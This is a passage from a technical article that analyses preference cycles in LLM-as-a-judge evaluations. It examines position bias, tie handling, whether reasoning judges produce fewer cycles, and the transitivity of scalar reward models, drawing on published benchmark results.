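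This calculation assumes that the judge is equally likely to err on every pair. A real judge probably misorders neighbours in the ranking more often than distant responses, and such errors produce fewer cycles. If the judge misorders A and B at rate e, and B and C at the same rate, but never A and C, the cycle rate is e². At an error rate of 10 percent, that is 1 percent instead of 9.

The Bradley-Terry model builds this in, because the chance of an error shrinks as the gap between two scores grows. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.731 each, and A beats C with probability 0.881. The two directions of the cycle then have these probabilities:

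- A beats B, B beats C, C beats A: 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.119 = 0.064
- B beats A, C beats B, A beats C: 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.881 = 0.064

The two directions of the cycle have a combined probability of 12.7 percent. They are equally likely for any scores. The ratio of their probabilities is the product of three odds, $\exp(s_A - s_B) \cdot \exp(s_B - s_C) \cdot \exp(s_C - s_A)$, which is always 1 because the three score gaps add up to zero.

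A judge with transitive underlying preferences can still produce a cycle in one of every eight triples when it judges each pair only once.

### What would show a cyclic preference

To show that a judge really prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a researcher would have to repeat each comparison many times, in both presentation orders. The preference is cyclic if each of the three verdicts comes up more than half the time.

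If cycles in one direction are more common than cycles in the other, that rules out the Bradley-Terry model, but not a true order. For example, if a judge ranks A above B and B above C but gets each comparison wrong 10 percent of the time, cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A are nine times as common as cycles in the opposite direction, even though the judge has no cyclic preference. The preference is cyclic if one direction turns up in more than half of all repetitions of the three comparisons, because each of its verdicts must then also have turned up more than half the time.

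Repeating the comparisons can't distinguish a cyclic preference from a mistake that the judge makes every time, for example because of a flaw in its training data. The difference hardly matters to someone who only uses the verdicts.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* estimates that a single verdict matches the most common verdict for its pair at least 97 percent of the time, based on a judge comparing 800 pairs of answers 20 times each. If the remaining 3 percent were spread evenly over all pairs, they would produce a cycle rate of about 2.9 percent, which is as high as many of the published rates. If they fell only on the two pairs of answers ranked next to each other in each triple, the error rate on those pairs would be 4.5 percent and the cycle rate about 0.2 percent. On this rough estimate, random variation between calls could explain most published cycles or only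 a small part of them, depending on which pairs it affects.

Gupta and Kumar call their cycles "sparse noise" in one place and "not random noise" in another. Neither description has much support. Their evidence for the first is that repairing the cycles did not improve agreement with human rankings. They repaired the cycles by choosing the ranking that overruled the fewest verdicts, and compared the result with a ranking by number of wins. With eight summarization systems to rank, swapping one pair of neighbours changes the agreement score by 0.071. The repair raised the score by exactly that much for Llama-3.1-70B, lowered it by that much for GPT-4o-mini and left it unchanged for the other two judges. Differences this small are weak evidence about the source of the cycles.

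To support the second description, they point out that cycles cluster in a few articles. But noise would cluster too if some articles have summaries of nearly equal quality. For example, Mistral-Small-3.1's 17 cycles on its worst article are only about one standard deviation above the average for coin flips, so its verdicts on that article look much like guesses.

### Closeness in quality

The Bradley-Terry model shows how strongly the cycle rate depends on how close the responses' scores are. The table is for three responses, with equal gaps between neighbouring scores and one verdict per pair.

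| Gap between neighbours | Chance that the better neighbour wins | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25.0% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 20.8% |
| 1 | 73% | 12.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.4% |

Xu and colleagues found the same tendency. GPT-4-Turbo's cycle rate was highest for the trio of similar models, whose AlpacaEval win rates were 26.5, 25.6 and 22.1 percent. Across all possible trios from 20 models, violations, including tie violations, were most common where the win rates were almost equal.

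GPT-3.5-Turbo, which barely distinguishes responses by quality, did not follow this pattern. What matters is how close the responses seem to the judge.

A model's overall win rate is also a rough guide to how close two responses to one prompt are in quality. The hard set in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* controls for this better, because a single model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, wrote all the answers. Judges' inconsistency scores were roughly three times as high on the hard set as on the easy set. To check whether Gemini's writing style was responsible, the researchers had Qwen3-235B-A22B write the answers instead, and the scores of the one judge they tested changed by only about 0.5 percent.

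Cycles that arise from close comparisons could be random or repeatable. Xu and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from its output, and averaged four probabilities per pair. Many of the cycles that remained were probably repeatable, so something other than chance must determine the judge's verdicts on close pairs.

### Position bias

Presentation order is one candidate. Imagine a judge that always picks the response shown first. Its cycle rate depends entirely on how the researcher arranges the pairs:

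- If A comes before B, B before C, and A before C, the verdicts never form a cycle.
- If A comes before B, B before C, and C before A, they always do.
- If the order is random for each pair, they form a cycle 25 percent of the time.

For the trio of similar models, Xu and colleagues divided the instructions by whether GPT-4-Turbo picked the same winner in both orders for each of the three pairs. The violations below are based on the average over both orders.

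| Instructions | Number | Cycles and tie violations | Cycles without the tie band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both orders for all three pairs | 217 | 1 (0.5%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Different winner for at least one pair | 588 | 67 (11.4%) | 22 (3.7%) |

This contrast doesn't prove that position bias caused the 67 violations. A judge is more likely to change its verdict with the order when two responses are close, so the second group also contains most of the close calls, which could themselves lead to violations. The same problem affects another of the paper's results, that violations become more common as the order has a larger effect on the judge's probabilities.

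A better test keeps the responses fixed and changes only how the researcher handles their order. Xu and colleagues compared averaging the judge's preferences over both orders with using a single random order per pair. With GPT-4-Turbo, averaging produced 17 to 44 percent fewer violations. Since the responses were the same, position bias must have caused at least some of the violations under random order.

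The size of the effect is plausible. In the trio of similar models, GPT-4-Turbo's verdict changed with the order on 970 pairs across 588 instructions, so at least 191 instructions had two or three such pairs. When order determines two or three of the verdicts in a triple, choosing the order at random produces a cycle 25 percent of the time. These instructions alone would therefore yield about 48 cycles, compared with 23 in total after averaging.

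The improvement was smallest in this same trio, at 17 percent. Averaging removes the position effect, but the three remain close, and a weak preference in either direction can still complete a cycle.

Averaging the verdicts from both orders slightly raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's violation rate. For more than 96 percent of instructions, the model's verdict on at least one pair changed with the order, and the two opposite preferences on such a pair often average out to a tie.

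Averaging probably replaced many of GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycles with tie violations. Without the tie band, its cycle rate after averaging is at most 2 percent, far below the rate a strongly position-biased judge would produce in random order. So swapping the order probably reduces cycles for a weak judge, even when total violations increase.

Xu and colleagues suggest that such a poor judge has so few cycles because other biases, like a preference for longer responses, dominate once the position effect cancels out. A judge that always prefers the longer response is often wrong, but its verdicts are transitive.

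They also argue that position bias can't be the only cause, because GPT-4-Turbo had a violation among the 217 instructions where order made no difference. This is true, but a single instruction is weak evidence for a cyclic preference. The result also doesn't show that cyclic preferences are rare in close comparisons, where they are most likely to appear, because leaving out order-dependent pairs leaves those comparisons out.

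### Competing and shifting criteria

A judge can have a stable cyclic preference without making any mistakes. Suppose it scores three responses on three criteria, from 1 (worst) to 3 (best), and prefers whichever of two responses scores higher on more criteria.

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Response A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity. A judge that picks the response that wins on more criteria would therefore produce the same cycle every time it repeated the comparisons. This is Condorcet's voting cycle, with criteria in place of voters. If the judge added up the scores instead, all three responses would tie at 6 points.

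Three criteria can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle if the judge prefers whichever response in a pair wins on most criteria. If the criteria were unrelated, 5.6 percent of triples would form a cycle. The rate should be lower in practice, because a response that is good on one criterion is often good on others. Competing criteria could therefore produce cycle rates like those in the published studies, although no experiment has shown that judges decide by a majority of criteria.

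Cycles can also arise when the judge changes its criteria from one pair to the next. In the boiling-water example, the judge rewarded brevity in one comparison and completeness in another. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* calls this situational preference and tests it by having the judge write a rubric for the question before seeing any pair of answers, then use that rubric for every pair.

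On the hard set, the rubric lowered Intra-Pair Instability (the share of pairs whose verdicts contradict each other when the order changes) by 16.1 percent. It lowered Weak Total Order Violation (TOV, the number of verdicts that would have to change to make the ranking consistent) by 11.0 percent. The paper concludes that judges have "extreme situational preferences" and that explicit rubrics can substantially reduce them.

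Most of the inconsistency remained with the rubric in place, so either shifting criteria are a minor cause or the judge didn't apply the rubric consistently.

The improvement also seems to come from less order dependence rather than fewer cycles. For all thirteen judges in the main test, order-dependent pairs accounted for at least 89 percent of TOV on the hard set. If the judge in the rubric test was similar, 16.1 percent fewer order-dependent pairs should have lowered TOV by at least 14 percent, but it fell by only 11.0 percent. So the rest of TOV, which includes any stable cycles, probably grew.

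Xu and colleagues similarly had GPT-4-Turbo write a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each instruction and then use it to compare the three similar models. Violations fell from 68 to 64 with the tie band and stayed at 23 without it. They suggest that the checklists weren't detailed enough to capture subtle differences.

Judges may also cycle because they compare two responses criterion by criterion and pick the one that wins on most criteria. This can produce cycles like the one in the table even when the criteria stay fixed. To rule out cycles, a judge would have to score each response separately, keep those scores and add them up, which would make it a single-response judge.

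### Forced and ambiguous ties

Some responses are equally good, such as three correct answers to an arithmetic problem. If a judge must pick a winner for each pair, it has to base its choice on something irrelevant. Three arbitrary choices form a cycle a quarter of the time. When only two of the three responses are equal, an arbitrary choice between them can't create a cycle, because either both beat the third or both lose to it.

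Allowing ties solves this problem but makes tie violations possible. When Xu and colleagues let GPT-4-Turbo declare ties, violations without the tie band rose from 47 to 92 of 805 instructions. The model wrote out its reasoning both with and without this option. With the band, which already turned weak preferences into ties, violations fell slightly, from 153 to 144.

*TrustJudge* attributes most transitivity violations to ambiguous ties. It distinguishes two types:

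- **Circular:** A beats B and B beats C, but A doesn't beat C.
- **Inequality:** A ties with B and B ties with C, but A doesn't tie with C.

Together, these types cover all 14 patterns that violate transitivity. In the paper's tests, most violations were the inequality type. The circular type can also involve a tie, so the share of violations with a tie is at least as large as the inequality type's share.

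The baseline procedure in these tests produces many ties. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and any disagreement between the two verdicts becomes a tie, even if the judge was fairly sure of itself in one order and undecided in the other. *TrustJudge* uses the judge's probabilities instead:

1. Show the judge the pair in both orders, and record its probabilities for the three possible verdicts each time.
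2. Match the verdicts by response rather than by position, so that "A is better" means the same thing in both orders.
3. Add the two probabilities for each verdict.
4. Choose the verdict with the largest sum.

For example, the judge might give these probabilities:

| | A is better | B is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B shown first | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
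| Sum | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

The baseline would record a tie because the winner changes with the order. With the sums, A wins, and a tie is possible only if the tie has the largest sum.

The results below are non-transitivity ratios, which give the share of subsets of four or five responses that contain at least one violation of either type.

| Judge | Four responses, baseline | Four responses, *TrustJudge* | Five responses, baseline | Five responses, *TrustJudge* |
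|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.42% | 8.07% | 54.69% | 17.76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.26% | 3.79% | 37.03% | 8.46% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.23% | 1.94% | 15.22% | 4.40% |
| GPT-4o | 11.70% | 2.83% | 24.33% | 6.01% |

The paper's abstract highlights the fall from 15.22 to 4.40 percent for Llama-3.1-70B without giving the subset size. These figures are the shares of five-response subsets with at least one violation among their ten triples. If violations were independent and equally likely in every triple, the figures would correspond to about 1.6 percent of triples before and 0.45 percent after. If violations tended to occur together in the same subsets, the true shares would be higher.

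The paper does report results for subsets of three in a separate test on 120 questions, in which judges compared responses on factuality, coherence and helpfulness. Averaged over the three criteria, Llama-3.1-70B's ratio fell from 18.29 to 5.48 percent, a 70 percent reduction that is almost the same as the 71 percent for subsets of five.

These reductions don't show how many cycles disappeared, because the ratio counts cycles and tie violations together. Fewer ties could account for the whole improvement. When Xu and colleagues removed the tie band from GPT-4-Turbo's preferences, its violation rate fell by 66 to 94 percent, depending on the trio, although the preferences were the same.

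Breaking ties can create cycles. If A, B and C all tie, there is no violation, but replacing the three ties with random wins produces a cycle a quarter of the time. Removing the tie option from a judge that guesses at random would lower its violation rate from 52 to 25 percent of triples but raise its cycle rate from 7.4 to 25 percent.

*TrustJudge* also tests another way to break ties, and the results suggest that the exact method matters less than having fewer ties. This method keeps the verdict from whichever order has the lower perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the judge finds a piece of text. Perplexity has no obvious connection to which response is better, but with Llama-3.1-70B and subsets of four, the method lowered the ratio from 7.23 to 2.18 percent, nearly as far as adding probabilities did (1.94 percent). With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it did better than adding probabilities, with a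 ratio of 4.80 percent compared with 6.26 percent.

Replacing ties with new verdicts also raised accuracy. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share of verdicts that matched the reference labels rose from 80.42 to 81.61 percent. Some gain would occur even if the judge's probabilities carried no information about quality. A tie always counts as wrong when the reference label is a win for one response, so breaking those ties with a coin flip would get half of them right.

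## Do judges that reason first produce fewer cycles?

The evidence doesn't show that judges that reason first produce fewer cycles. In the most direct test, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo reason before each verdict, and transitivity violations roughly doubled. In other experiments, reasoning often made verdicts less dependent on the order in which the responses were presented, especially when one response was clearly better. But a judge can become less sensitive to order without producing fewer cycles.

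"Reasoning" can also refer to three changes. A developer can ask an ordinary model to write an analysis before its verdict, raise the effort setting of a model that already reasons, or train a judge to reason. Prompts and effort settings don't change the model's weights, so any difference comes from the text the judge writes. Training also changes the weights, and often the data, which makes it harder to tell what the reasoning contributed.

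### Asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason

Xu and colleagues tested six prompts on 2,415 pairs of responses from their three similar models. The prompts differ in whether they ask for reasoning, supply the checklist and allow ties.

| Prompt | Pairs with the same winner in both orders | Instructions where this held for all three pairs | Violations with the tie band | Violations without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
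| Verdict only | 1,445 | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Verdict only, checklist | 1,424 | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Reasoning | 1,709 | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Reasoning, checklist | 1,654 | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Reasoning, ties allowed | 1,463 | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Reasoning, checklist, ties allowed | 1,401 | 181 | 193 | 139 |

Reasoning reduced position bias. The number of pairs whose winner changed with the order of presentation fell 27 percent, from 970 to 706. Yet violations rose from 68 to 153 with the tie band and from 23 to 47 without it. The second increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Even in the least favourable case, where no instruction had a violation under both prompts, the difference would be nearly three standard errors.

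The two highest counts without the band can include tie violations, because those prompts allowed ties.

### Why averaging may be responsible

The increase may come from averaging the judge's probabilities over the two presentation orders. Without reasoning, a judge might give A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.30 when A comes second. The average is 0.625, so A wins even though the verdict changed with the order.

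After a written analysis, the verdict usually follows from the analysis, so the probability of a verdict for A should be close to 0 or 1. If the analysis favours A in one order and B in the other, the two probabilities might be 0.99 and 0.01, which average to 0.50, a tie. Reasoning would then produce fewer order-dependent pairs, but more of those pairs would end up as ties.

This explanation is an inference, but it fits the published counts. The 706 order-dependent pairs are spread over 504 instructions, so between 101 and 202 of those instructions have two or three such pairs. The table below uses this range.

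| | Verdict only | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Order-dependent pairs | 970 | 706 |
| Instructions with at least one | 588 | 504 |
| Instructions with two or three | 191–382 | 101–202 |
| Expected cycles if chance decided those pairs | 48–96 | 25–51 |
| Observed violations without the tie band, among instructions with at least one | 22 | 46 |

If every order-dependent pair became a tie under the tie band, each instruction with exactly two such pairs would be a tie violation. For the reasoning judge, this could account for most of the 152 violations among order-dependent instructions. The verdict-only judge has more instructions with exactly two such pairs but only 67 violations, so many of its order-dependent pairs probably averaged out to a clear winner.

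Without the band, tiny differences in probability decide the pairs that average close to one half. If those differences are arbitrary, three responses with two or three such pairs among them form a cycle a quarter of the time. The reasoning judge's 46 violations fall within the range this predicts. The verdict-only judge's 22 violations are well below the range predicted for it, which suggests that its averages still carry information about which response it prefers.

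If this is right, the effect of reasoning depends on how a developer uses the judge. Reasoning might reduce cycles when the developer compares each pair once, in random order, because fewer verdicts depend on the order. It could increase cycles when the developer averages both orders, because averaging works best when the judge's probabilities reflect how strongly it prefers each response.

Averaging over the two orders can't explain violations in which the judge preferred the same response from each pair in both orders. The prompt with reasoning and a checklist produced 5 of these violations in 268 instructions, and they must be cycles because the prompt didn't allow ties. Reasoning without the checklist produced only one in 301 instructions, but with so few violations the difference could be chance.

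Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning brings out the judge's own criteria, which may conflict with the checklist. Conflicting criteria could produce stable cycles, as in the earlier example of a judge that decides by a majority of criteria. Five cases are too few to show that this happened.

### Taking the explanation away

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tests the opposite change by repeating the Sage benchmark with an instruction to output only the verdict, without the usual explanation. The table gives the TOV scores, where lower means more consistent.

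| Judge | Easy set, with explanation | Easy set, verdict only | Hard set, with explanation | Hard set, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 1.091 | 1.265 | 4.079 | 4.239 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.326 | 1.471 | 4.350 | 4.280 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 1.485 | 1.626 | 5.183 | 5.691 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.919 | 1.952 | 6.078 | 5.849 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 1.759 | 2.222 | 6.362 | 6.993 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.448 | 2.715 | 6.435 | 9.780 |
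| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite | 2.091 | 2.906 | 6.571 | 8.437 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 2.158 | 2.319 | 6.700 | 6.928 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 2.380 | 1.989 | 7.446 | 5.504 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 4.430 | 4.468 | 7.687 | 8.736 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2.485 | 2.182 | 7.756 | 6.905 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.496 | 2.323 | 7.865 | 6.665 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.410 | 5.710 | 8.869 | 9.588 |

Without explanations, ten of the thirteen judges became less consistent on the easy set, and eight did on the hard set. The largest changes on the hard set were a 52 percent increase for Qwen3-30B-A3B and a 26 percent decrease for DeepSeek-V3.

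The researchers conclude that weaker models need the explanation on hard comparisons, while top models can do without it. The table only loosely supports this, because GPT-4o-mini and the small Qwen3-4B also improved on the hard set without explanations, while Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most consistent judge, got slightly worse.

The results for mathematics questions suggest that the effect of the explanation depends instead on how close the answers are in quality. On the easy set, removing the explanation raised TOV for twelve of the thirteen judges. On the hard set, where the answers are closer in quality, it lowered TOV for nine of them. Gemini-2.5-Pro's TOV rose from 0.924 to 1.135 on the easy questions but fell from 3.661 to 2.517 on the hard ones.

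One possible reason is that an explanation helps when there is an error to find. If one answer is wrong, working through both should reveal the error whichever answer comes first. If all six answers are correct, the judge may instead base its verdict on a minor difference, and which difference it uses may depend on the order.

A second measure in the paper shows a similar split. Each judge also scored the answers one at a time, and the researchers checked how often the pairwise winner had the higher average score. Pairwise verdicts that always matched fixed scores could never form a cycle. Without explanations, the match rate fell for nine judges on the easy set and rose for nine on the hard set. But no judge matched on more than 42 percent of the hard pairs, which is too low to infer how often the verdicts cycle.

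TOV doesn't isolate cycles either. Subtracting the changes that order-dependent pairs make unavoidable leaves an average remainder on the hard set of 0.38 with explanations and 0.35 without. Explanations raised the remainder for eight judges and lowered it for five. Any stable cycles are included in this remainder, so the experiment provides no evidence that explanations generally reduce them.

That comparison has a weakness, because a judge that changes most of its verdicts when the order changes has few pairs left that could form a stable cycle. When Qwen3-30B-A3B gave no explanations, its remainder fell from 0.24 to 0.05, but the share of pairs with contradictory verdicts rose from 41 to 65 percent.

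The experiment probably didn't remove reasoning for some judges. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro generate reasoning before their answers, and an instruction to leave out the explanation wouldn't necessarily stop that.

The paper also tests ChatEval, in which several copies of one model debate the answers before a verdict. On the hard set, debate raised Qwen3-4B's TOV from 5.849 to 10.050. It lowered Qwen3-30B-A3B's TOV from a verdict-only score of 9.780 to 8.395, but a single explanation gave the same judge a much better score of 6.435.

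Debate can backfire, perhaps because agents adopt each other's errors. In one transcript, the first agent wrongly claimed that the Chicxulub asteroid impact produced no tektites, a kind of natural glass. The other agents accepted this and based their arguments on it.

### Turning reasoning on or up

Some models let the user adjust how much the model reasons without changing its weights. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tests gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The model's verdicts were more consistent at high effort than at low effort, but the paper's introduction calls the gain from deeper reasoning "a minor enhancement".

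The same passage describes the gain from a fixed rubric as larger than the gain from more effort, so more effort presumably lowered TOV by less than the rubric's 11.0 percent. A drop in the number of order-dependent pairs could explain the entire reduction from more effort.

Qwen3 models have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare the same judge with and without reasoning on 1,000 examples from RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is known to be better. The researchers changed something irrelevant about each comparison and measured how often the verdict stayed the same.

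| Change to the comparison | Qwen3-4B, thinking off | Qwen3-4B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the two responses | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claim that 90 percent of people prefer one response | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Name a supposed author, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Mention a demographic group | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence about one assistant | 89.2% | 93.8% |
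| Make the worse response longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |
| Average | 85.3% | 91.1% |

The most relevant test here is swapping the order of the responses. Thinking reduced the share of pairs whose verdict depended on the order from 16.6 to 8.7 percent. Most of the gain came from RewardBench's reasoning category, where consistency rose from 76.4 to 96.4 percent. Consistency on ordinary chat responses stayed at 95.3 percent.

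Better accuracy probably explains much of this. In the reasoning category, accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 77.1 to 96.1 percent, almost exactly matching the rise in consistency. A judge that identifies the correct response in both orders is automatically consistent. Accuracy gives no such advantage when two responses are equally good, which is when cycles are most likely.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, also switched thinking on and off, using Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. They found that reasoning improved accuracy most on mathematics and coding. It helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes lowered accuracy.

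Zhang and colleagues conclude from individual cases that reasoning helps when a verdict requires explicit checking, but can hurt when it brings in irrelevant considerations. This could cause cycles if the judge raises a different irrelevant consideration for each pair, because its criteria would shift between comparisons, much as they did in the boiling-water example. The paper's benchmarks contain isolated pairs, so they can't show whether this happens.

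### Training a judge to reason

DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are natural to compare because DeepSeek built both on the same base model and used reinforcement learning to improve R1's reasoning. When both judges explain their verdicts, R1 is more consistent, with a TOV 26 percent lower than V3's on Sage's easy set and 15 percent lower on the hard set.

R1's advantage over V3 on the hard set depends on the prompt. When V3 gives only a verdict, its TOV falls to 5.504, which is better than R1's score with an explanation (6.362) or without one (6.993). On the easy set, R1 with an explanation still beats V3 under either prompt.

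These models differ in more than reasoning. The tested versions came out two months apart, and anything DeepSeek did to either one after training their shared base model could have affected its judgments. R1's training also focused on problems such as mathematics and code, which may not teach a model to compare responses consistently.

JudgeLRM is a closer test because its developers used reinforcement learning to train it specifically as a reasoning judge. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* compares two sizes of JudgeLRM with their base models, along with four other fine-tuned judges.

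| Fine-tuned judge | Starting model | Easy set, TOV before and after | Hard set, TOV before and after | Change on hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | 8.131 → 7.798 | 11.211 → 11.471 | +2% |
| M-Prometheus-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | 8.131 → 3.735 | 11.211 → 7.745 | −31% |
| JudgeLRM-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 6.455 → 5.642 | 12.435 → 10.291 | −17% |
| M-Prometheus-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 6.455 → 3.239 | 12.435 → 8.183 | −34% |
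| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | Mistral-7B | 6.027 → 5.718 | 11.566 → 9.509 | −18% |
| Skywork-Critic-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.410 → 1.879 | 8.869 → 6.642 | −25% |

(The paper prints a 13 percent reduction for JudgeLRM-7B on the hard set, but its own scores give 17 percent.)

M-Prometheus improved much more than JudgeLRM from the same starting models, but the two families differ in both their data and their training method. M-Prometheus was trained on 480,000 multilingual examples of assessments and comparisons, and it can also produce written feedback. The comparison therefore doesn't show that training a judge to reason is a bad idea.

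The researchers blame JudgeLRM's weak results on its training data, which often rewards length. In one example, a direct "no" to a yes-or-no question gets a score of 2, while a rambling list of unrelated questions gets a 4. Learning to prefer length can explain poor judgments, but it doesn't fully explain inconsistent ones, because a judge that always prefers longer answers is consistent. Contradictory labels are a more likely cause, because they give the judge no single rule to learn.

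*Reward Reasoning Model* has a better control. It compares RRM, a reasoning judge, with DirectJudge, which was trained from the same base models on the same data but gives its verdict immediately. The table gives their accuracy on RewardBench.

| Judge | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectJudge-7B | 86.0% | 69.7% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| RRM-7B | 87.7% | 70.4% | 80.7% | 90.0% | 82.2% |
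| DirectJudge-32B | 96.1% | 85.1% | 89.5% | 90.9% | 90.4% |
| RRM-32B | 94.7% | 81.1% | 90.7% | 98.3% | 91.2% |

Training to reason helped greatly on mathematics and code but much less elsewhere, and it lowered accuracy on safety for the smaller judge and on both kinds of chat for the larger one. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in thinking mode. Since the overall gains are only 2.0 and 0.8 points, there is little reason to expect a large change in cycles on ordinary prompts.

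The same benchmark table includes two other reasoning judges, DeepSeek-GRM-27B at 86.0 percent accuracy and RM-R1 at 80.1 to 90.9 percent, depending on its size. These accuracy figures can't be converted into cycle rates. But the pairwise form of J1 shows that a judge can learn to reason and still be strongly order-dependent.

### From accurate pairs to transitive triples

Accuracy is a poor guide to cycles because a judge can make many errors and still rank the answers consistently. If each judge's errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, its cycle rate would be e(1 − e), where e is its error rate. That would be 14.6 percent for RRM-7B and 15.9 percent for DirectJudge-7B. Most published cycle rates are far lower, probably in part because many of the judges' mistakes are systematic, such as always favouring a certain style.

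Consistency on pairs is more relevant, but it doesn't guarantee transitivity either. A judge could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A regardless of presentation order. It would score 100 percent on the swap test but produce a cycle whenever it compared the three responses.

Greater consistency should still help a developer who compares each pair once in random order. If the order-dependent pairs in the swap results from Jayarao and colleagues were spread independently over triples, 7.4 percent of triples would contain two or three such pairs without thinking. Random ordering would turn a quarter of these into cycles, or 1.8 percent of all triples. With thinking, 0.5 percent of all triples would become cycles.

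This is only a rough estimate of one source of cycles. It leaves out triples with a single order-dependent pair, and real order-dependent pairs probably cluster among similar responses. It also excludes stable cycles, which reasoning could make more or less common.

### What a clean test would hold fixed

The evidence supports only the narrow claim that reasoning makes verdicts less dependent on order when there is a real difference to find. It is still unclear whether reasoning makes cycles rarer. The result from Xu and colleagues comes from one 2023 OpenAI judge and one trio of models, and averaging may have produced the increase.

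A clean test would compare judges that differ only in whether they reason. It would need to hold these things fixed:

- The weights, for example by switching thinking on and off in one model. To study training instead, researchers could use two judges with the same base model and data, as RRM and DirectJudge have.
- The responses, with at least three per prompt. Some sets should have clear quality differences and others should come from a single model.
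- The sampling settings. Jayarao and colleagues followed Qwen's recommendations and used a temperature of 0.6 with thinking and 0.7 without it.
- The tie rule, preferably with a forced choice so that every triple can form a cycle.
- The computing budget. In the same study, thinking cost Qwen3-4B between 1.5 and 2.5 times as much computation, so a fair alternative would be to call the faster judge more than once and take a majority vote.

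Researchers should also keep every verdict from both orders of each pair, not just the average. They could then count cycles in three ways: using one verdict per pair from a randomly chosen order, using the combined verdict from both orders, and using only pairs whose verdict never changes. Comparing these counts would show whether reasoning affects position bias, random variation or the judge's stable preferences.

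The test would have to be larger than most existing ones because cycles are rare. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between a cycle rate of 3 percent and one of 1.5 percent, it would need about 1,500 independent triples per judge. Xu and colleagues had 805 for each trio.

Existing verdicts may answer part of this question. Each of Sage's two sets contains 13,000 triples, and the thirteen judges have already given verdicts on them with and without an explanation. Counting the cycles in those verdicts would show whether explanations reduce cycles, at least for the judges that reason only when prompted.

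## What is a scalar reward model's guaranteed transitivity worth?

A scalar reward model has a cycle rate of zero as long as each response gets the same score in every comparison. A reasoning judge can at best match that rate. The guarantee ensures that a ranking exists, but it doesn't make the ranking accurate.

### Zero cycles at any accuracy

Suppose a reward model scores responses by length alone. For the boiling-water prompt, it ranks C first, B second and A last. This puts all three pairs in the right order if the user wants a full explanation and in the wrong order if the user wants a single figure, but the cycle rate is zero in both cases.

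| Grader | Correct pairs | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|
| Length scores, when longer is always better | 100% | 0% |
| Length scores, when longer is always worse | 0% | 0% |
| One random score per response, reused in every comparison | 50% | 0% |
| A coin flip for each pair | 50% | 25% |
| A judge that errs at random on 5% of pairs | 95% | 4.75% |

By cycle rate alone, the judge in the last row looks worse than random scores, although it is right almost twice as often.

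Trained reward models have a milder form of this problem. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, trained a scalar reward model from Qwen3-4B and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that checks whether a model can pick the response with better content regardless of style. The model's cycle rate is zero on both the easy and the hard pairs, but its accuracy fell from 86.7 percent on the easy pairs to 61.6 percent on the hard ones, where style is most misleading.

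### Where the guarantee lapses

Transitivity is guaranteed only if the reward model gives each response a single score, computed without the other responses, and that score is used in every comparison. Some models called reward models instead take two responses as input and output a preference between them, so their preferences can form cycles, as those of pairwise judges can.

A judge that samples a new score for every comparison also loses the guarantee of transitivity. *Z-Reward* (2026), which scores images against the prompts that produced them, removes part of this randomness. Its larger "teacher" model writes out its reasoning, assigns a probability to each possible score and takes the weighted average instead of sampling one score. The average can still vary from run to run because the reasoning before it can differ.

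Because reasoning takes a lot of compute, the developers train a smaller "student" model to predict the teacher's score distribution directly. The student processes one image at a time and samples no text, so the guarantee of transitivity should hold again.

A model can also lose the guarantee without any randomness. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model for questions about images and videos that reads all the candidate responses in one pass and gives each a number. Each response's score can depend on the responses before it but not on those after it, so the response in second place can get a different score depending on which response comes first.

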